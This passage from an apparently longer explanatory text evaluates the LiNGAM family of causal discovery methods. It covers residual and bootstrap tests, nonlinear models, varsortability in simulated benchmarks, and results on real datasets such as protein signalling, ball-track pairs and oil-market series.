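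The bootstrap is more useful when the data contain too little information to determine the causal direction. With Gaussian data, the average support was 43 per cent for the correct direction and 57 per cent for the wrong one, which suggests that neither result was reliable. But these are averages over 100 datasets, and the support within a single dataset could be more one-sided.

Testing the residuals addresses the model itself. Prakash and colleagues fit a model in each direction and test whether it fits the data and leaves residuals independent of the predictor. There are four possible outcomes. If the test rejects only one direction, the result favours the other. If it rejects both, neither model is adequate, perhaps because the relation is nonlinear. If it rejects neither, the sample may be too small or the direction unidentifiable. This is how the tests performed on the same simulated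 data, using linear models:

| Simulated data | Correct direction | Wrong direction | No direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, clearly non-Gaussian | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear, r = 1.5 or 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% (both rejected) |
| Linear, slightly non-Gaussian noise | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Linear, Gaussian | 0% | 0% | 100% (neither rejected) |

Because of this caution, the tests gave a direction in only 70 per cent of the datasets in the third row, while DirectLiNGAM was right in 96 per cent. However, the tests never gave the wrong direction in any of these simulations. Prakash and colleagues also recommend repeating both tests on bootstrap samples and reporting how often each of the four outcomes occurs.

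With shared volatility and enough data, the tests should reject both directions, because the residual depends on the predictor even in the true direction. But the tests cannot detect every violation. The two microphone signals have the same distribution as the running example even though they share a hidden common cause, so the tests would wrongly favour an arrow from the first signal to the second, and more data would strengthen that result.

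No real relation is perfectly linear, so with enough observations the tests may reject both directions even when the departure from linearity is too small to affect the causal order. A rejection does not show how serious the violation is or which assumption failed.

The method also handles only two variables at a time. Testing every pair separately could produce arrows from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Prakash and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues that handles more variables and returns every causal order that a test of fit does not reject. With two variables, it can return one order, both or neither. They also describe a test by Schkoda and Drton of whether a linear non-Gaussian model fits at all, with or without hidden common causes, rather than of which variable causes the other.

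### Nonlinear additive-noise models

If the relation is curved, we can replace the straight line with a curve. An additive-noise model assumes

x2 = f(x1) + e2

where e2 is independent of x1 and f can be nonlinear. To find the direction, we fit a curve both ways and compare the residuals, as DirectLiNGAM does with straight lines.

This works in the alarm example. If f can jump at the threshold, it predicts the alarm perfectly from the temperature, and the residual is always zero. In the other direction, the best prediction of the temperature is its average for the alarm's current state. The residual then has a standard deviation of 0.94 when the alarm is off and 0.34 when it is on, so it depends on the alarm, and the comparison puts the temperature first.

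The noise must still be additive and independent of the cause, with no hidden common causes or feedback. Even then, the causal direction can't be identified for some combinations of curves and distributions, including the linear Gaussian case. *Causal Discovery with Score Matching on Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (2023) shows that a method that wrongly assumes Gaussian noise can infer the reverse direction, even though the true noise distributions would favour the correct one.

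A post-nonlinear model is more general because it adds a second, invertible function, as when a sensor distorts its reading:

x2 = f2(f1(x1) + e2)

Prakash and colleagues applied their tests to data from such a model, with a logarithm as f1 and a hyperbolic tangent as f2. When they specified both functions correctly, the tests identified the causal direction in all 100 datasets. When they replaced one or both functions with a straight line, the tests identified no direction in any dataset. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate both functions. Prakash and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests have no general theoretical guarantee for this class of models.

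We can relax linearity and independence together only so far. Mesters and colleagues note that any variable can be written as its average given another variable, plus a residual whose average is zero at every value of the other variable. So if we allow any curve and require only this of the residual, both causal directions fit every dataset.

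## How LiNGAM has performed on real data

Researchers can measure how often LiNGAM is right on real data only if they already know the causal graph. Datasets with known graphs are scarce, because people usually turn to causal discovery when they cannot run the experiments that would reveal the graph. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledged in the 2006 LiNGAM paper that verifying a model takes controlled experiments, since tests of fit can only reject one.

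Most tests therefore use simulated data, usually generated from the model that the algorithm assumes. *AdaPS-LiNGAM*, for example, generates all its test data from LiNGAM models with uniform or Laplace disturbances. With 100 observations of 200 variables, its method reached an F1 score of 0.905 on the sparsest graphs with uniform disturbances, compared with 0.315 for DirectLiNGAM. This is a large improvement for data that follow a LiNGAM model, but it is not evidence that real data follow one.

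Suzuki also relies on simulations, although he writes that independence rarely holds exactly in real data and that hidden common causes are widespread. In his simulations without hidden common causes, every disturbance followed a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom. His software used the same distribution to score candidate orders, which gave it an advantage over competing methods.

### Sorting variables by variance

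Simulated data can also give away the causal order by accident, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, demonstrate. Suppose x1 affects x2 with coefficient w and the two have no other connection. Then

Var(x2) = w² Var(x1) + Var(disturbance of x2)

Benchmarks often draw w at random with a magnitude between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of the time the magnitude exceeds 1, and the effect must then vary more than its cause. With smaller coefficients the effect often still varies more, because the disturbance adds variance. Variance therefore tends to grow along a chain of causes.

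Reisach and colleagues define "varsortability" as the share of causal paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 0.5 means that variance is uninformative about causal order, as in the running example, where x1 and x2 both have variance 1. The average was above 0.94 in their simulated linear graphs.

They then built a deliberately simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM. After they rescaled every variable to variance 1, the baseline and NOTEARS both did far worse. A similar effect had already appeared in a climate-data competition, where ordinary regression on the raw data beat dedicated causal discovery algorithms.

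DirectLiNGAM does not benefit from this shortcut, because its results do not depend on units. ICA-LiNGAM is sensitive to units, so it can benefit when effects vary more than their causes. Units in real data are chosen for convenience, so the same sensitivity can just as easily lead it to the wrong order.

Rescaling the variables still leaves some clues to their causal order in the correlations. In a chain of three variables with coefficients of 1 and disturbances of variance 1, the correlation is 0.71 between the first two variables and 0.82 between the last two. Reisach and colleagues show that guessing that the causal order follows the direction in which correlations grow beats chance on rescaled simulated chains.

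### Time series with a known order

Shimizu and colleagues tested ICA-LiNGAM on 22 economic and environmental time series, where the correct order is known because a later value cannot cause an earlier one. They cut each series into overlapping windows of three, five or seven consecutive values, treated the positions in the window as variables, and checked whether the algorithm put them in chronological order. They repeated each analysis 100 times with different starting values for FastICA.

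The algorithm found the correct order in five series and the exact reverse in nine. In one series it found no effects, and in the other seven its answers were inconsistent. The paper examines one series of each kind.

| Series | Observations | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly precipitation, Eastport | 768 | Correct order | Each value depends on the previous two, roughly as assumed |
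| Daily IBM share price | 3,333 | Reversed order | Close to a random walk |
| Daily precipitation, Hveravellir | 792 | Mostly no effects | No significant dependence on earlier days |
| Monthly carbon dioxide, Mauna Loa | 372 | Inconsistent | Trend and seasons, perhaps nonlinearity or hidden causes |

Only five of the 14 series with a consistent order came out the right way round, which is no better than guessing. The share price partly explains this, because it resembles a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent step. A random walk also looks like a random walk when reversed, since each value is the later one minus that step, so the data do not reveal which way time runs. The algorithm nevertheless returned the same wrong order in every run. All the runs used the same observations, so their agreement shows only that the starting values did not affect the result.

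LiNGAM assumes there are no hidden common causes, which is doubtful here. If each value depends on the previous two, the value just before a window influences the first two values inside it but is missing from the algorithm's input. Shimizu and colleagues knew this and examined how strongly each series depended on its past before running the test. They deliberately chose varied data rather than looking for series that fitted the model, and described their real-data examples as "rather limited".

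### The protein-signalling data

The most popular real-data benchmark comes from a 2005 study by Sachs and colleagues, who measured 11 proteins and phospholipids in individual human immune cells. Researchers compare the graphs their methods infer from these data with a reference network of signalling pathways. According to *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026), this network came largely from interventions, so it does not depend on the assumptions of LiNGAM or competing methods.

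*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) compares 12 methods on 7,466 cells, using a reference graph with 17 arrows. The table shows some of the results. The structural Hamming distance counts errors in the arrows, and the structural intervention distance counts the pairs of variables, out of 110, for which a method's graph would wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. Lower is better for both. PC is a standard method based on conditional independence, and DAGMA is a more recent relative of NOTEARS.

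| Method | Hamming distance | Intervention distance |
|---|---|---|
| DAGMA | 12 | 42 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 14 | 50 |
| NOTEARS | 17 | 48 |
| Sorting by variance | 19 | 49 |
| PC | 22 | 49 |
| Random graph | 33 | 56 |

DirectLiNGAM ranks second in this selection on the first measure, but a graph with no arrows would score 17. On the second measure, which is closer to what a causal graph is used for, DirectLiNGAM does no better than sorting by variance, even though variance carries little information about causal order in these data. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of only 0.57.

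The ranking changes with the version of the data. *EML-CD* (2026) uses only 853 cells and reports a Hamming distance of 11 for PC and, again, 14 for DirectLiNGAM. The reported precision and recall imply that DirectLiNGAM drew five arrows, three of them correct, while PC found six of the 17 true arrows. But *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* reports a distance of 17 for PC on a dataset of the same size. The two PC results differ by six, twice the gap between PC and DirectLiNGAM in *EML-CD*, so the data do not support a firm ranking of the two methods.

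Researchers also disagree about the reference graph. *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) uses a graph with 20 arrows instead of 17, and reports distances of 21 for DAGMA and 22 for NOTEARS, far above those in the table. Different settings may explain part of the gap. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) uses a version from a popular software package that contains a loop, so no method that assumes an acyclic graph, including LiNGAM, could reproduce it exactly.

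Several of LiNGAM's other assumptions are doubtful for these cells. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) notes that the data violate the linear Gaussian assumption. LiNGAM relies on non-Gaussian disturbances, so this violation is a problem for it only if the relations are nonlinear. The larger dataset also combines cells from different experimental conditions, and a single set of equations may not describe them all.

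### Cause–effect pairs and a ball track

Testing on two-variable datasets avoids arguments about whole networks. Mooij and colleagues assembled a collection of such datasets, the Tübingen cause–effect pairs, in which the causal direction seems clear from general knowledge. Methods such as PC can't determine the direction because there is no third variable to condition on, and the natural baseline is random guessing.

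Prakash and colleagues applied DirectLiNGAM and their own residual tests to three of the pairs, which they picked because the scatter plots looked roughly linear, which should suit LiNGAM. Two of the pairs come from a physical experiment built for the collection. A ball rolls down a track past two sensors, which record its speed near the start and further along. Its release position strongly affects the first speed, so an adult chose some of the positions and a four-year-old child chose the rest to make them less systematic. The third pair is daily temperature and ozone readings from Chaumont in Switzerland, and the accepted answer is that temperature affects ozone.

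| Dataset | Observations | DirectLiNGAM | Bootstrap support for its answer | Residual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball track, first set-up | 94 | Wrong | 61% | Correct direction |
| Ball track, second set-up | 202 | Wrong | 61% | Neither direction rejected |
| Temperature and ozone | 365 | Wrong | 52% | Both directions rejected |

Three datasets are too few to estimate how often DirectLiNGAM is right, and guessing by coin toss would get all three wrong one time in eight. The bootstrap figures were also low enough that a careful user would have doubted the results. Still, all three errors occurred on data that looked suitable for the method.

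On the first ball track, the residual tests identified the correct direction in 62 per cent of bootstrap samples but rejected both directions in 29 per cent, which suggests that the linear model does not fit well. The relation between the two speeds may be slightly curved, because their squares differ by a constant if the ball drops a fixed height between the sensors and friction is negligible. On the second track, where the ball had less room to accelerate, the tests rejected neither direction. The sample may be too small, or the disturbances too close to Gaussian, to tell the directions apart.

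The problem with the ozone data is probably a hidden common cause. Prakash and colleagues cite an analysis by Schkoda and Drton in which a linear model became acceptable once it included one hidden variable. Sunlight is a plausible candidate, because it warms the air and also drives the reactions that form ozone. If sunlight explains much of the correlation, the reference answer is less certain than the collection implies.

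A ball track tests only one causal arrow at a time. The light tunnel described earlier also has known causes and has many more variables, so it could serve as a harder test.

### The oil market

LiNGAM suits economic data because economists cannot run experiments on, for example, the world oil market, and the disturbances are rarely Gaussian. Mesters and colleagues analysed six monthly series from January 1975 to June 2025 (606 months). The series were the oil price, world oil production, oil inventories, US industrial production, US consumer prices, and surprises in announcements by OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. They measured these surprises by sudden movements in oil futures prices around each announcement.

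They first regressed every series on the previous 24 months of all six, leaving only the unpredictable part of each month. They then ran DirectLiNGAM on these remainders and tested whether the estimated disturbances were independent. The test rejected independence (p = 0.024). One possible explanation is that periods of turbulence affect several series at once, as in the shared-volatility example.

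Only part of the true causal order is known. Känzig argues in an earlier study that OPEC surprises should come first, because they do not respond to the other series within the month. Oil production should also come early, since producers cannot change their output quickly. DirectLiNGAM did not put the surprises first, and it put production last.

DirectLiMIAM, which allows shared volatility, produced a more plausible order: surprises, production, inventories, industrial production, oil price and consumer prices. A test of its weaker assumption gave a p-value of 0.772. The test used the same data as the search for the order, which makes a good fit more likely.

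The estimated effects support only part of this order, namely that the oil price comes after the surprises and consumer prices come after the oil price. With each remainder scaled to variance 1, a surprise raises the oil price by 0.21 and the oil price raises consumer prices by 0.57, each with a standard error of 0.05. But all six estimated effects among the first four variables are within two standard errors of zero. If these variables barely influence one another within a month, almost any order of the four would fit. Mesters and colleagues cite the positive link from surprises to production as further support, but its estimate is 0.033 with a standard error of 0.043.

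### Sleep problems and depression

In medicine there is often no accepted answer to check LiNGAM's results against. Prakash and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Rosenström and colleagues used LiNGAM to investigate whether sleep problems cause depression or the reverse. The study used the bootstrap to measure uncertainty. Prakash and colleagues judge that its method had to choose a direction even if the result should have been inconclusive, and that it left the consequences of violated assumptions unclear.

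Several of LiNGAM's assumptions are doubtful for this question. Poor sleep can worsen a person's mood, which can then disturb sleep, but LiNGAM does not allow such a loop. Chronic pain or stress could cause both problems. Many people in the general population also report few symptoms, so questionnaire scores cluster near the bottom of the scale. LiNGAM would use this skew as evidence about causal direction, even if the skew came from the design of the questionnaire.

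A stable bootstrap result would not settle any of these doubts. Two trials would give better evidence, one that treats insomnia and then measures depression, and one that does the reverse. If treating each condition improved the other, then each would be a cause of the other, and neither of LiNGAM's two possible answers describes that.

### The defenders' case

People who defend LiNGAM can accept most of these results and still recommend it as a source of hypotheses. The best example is the data on 853 immune cells, where three of DirectLiNGAM's five arrows were correct. An arrow drawn at random between two of the 11 variables would be correct about 15 per cent of the time, so five random arrows would include three or more correct ones only about 3 per cent of the time. PC found more of the network, but its precision was 43 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for DirectLiNGAM. For a laboratory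 that can run only a few experiments, a short list with a high share of correct arrows may be more useful than a longer list with a lower share.

This argument is strongest when the hypothesis is easy to test. Prakash and colleagues mention a study that used LiNGAM to look for causes of nitrogen oxide emissions in a coal-fired power plant. An operator who doubts a suggested cause may be able to adjust it and watch the emissions. Acting on a wrong causal arrow does much more harm when the subject is inflation or depression.

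Agreement with known time order is weaker support. In the 2006 test, a user with a new dataset and no known order could not have told the five correct results from the nine reversed ones, since both were equally stable. Defenders can fairly count the Hveravellir precipitation series as another success, because finding no effects was the right answer there. They can also argue that a random walk is an unfair test.

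Background knowledge can prevent some errors. If the researchers had specified in DirectLiNGAM that nothing else in the oil data affects OPEC surprises within the month, it could not have placed them later in the order. They would still have had to check where it placed production. Direct evidence of such gains on real data is limited. On 100 bootstrap samples of the immune-cell data, *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* gave PC prior knowledge about groups of variables. The average Hamming distance fell from 22.9 to 21.5, but the F1 score for arrows rose only from 34.0 to 34.1 per cent.

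If the whole causal order is known and there are no hidden common causes, ordinary regression gives the direct effects without relying on non-Gaussianity. LiNGAM is most useful when some causal directions are already known and a few remain open, preferably ones that an experiment could check.
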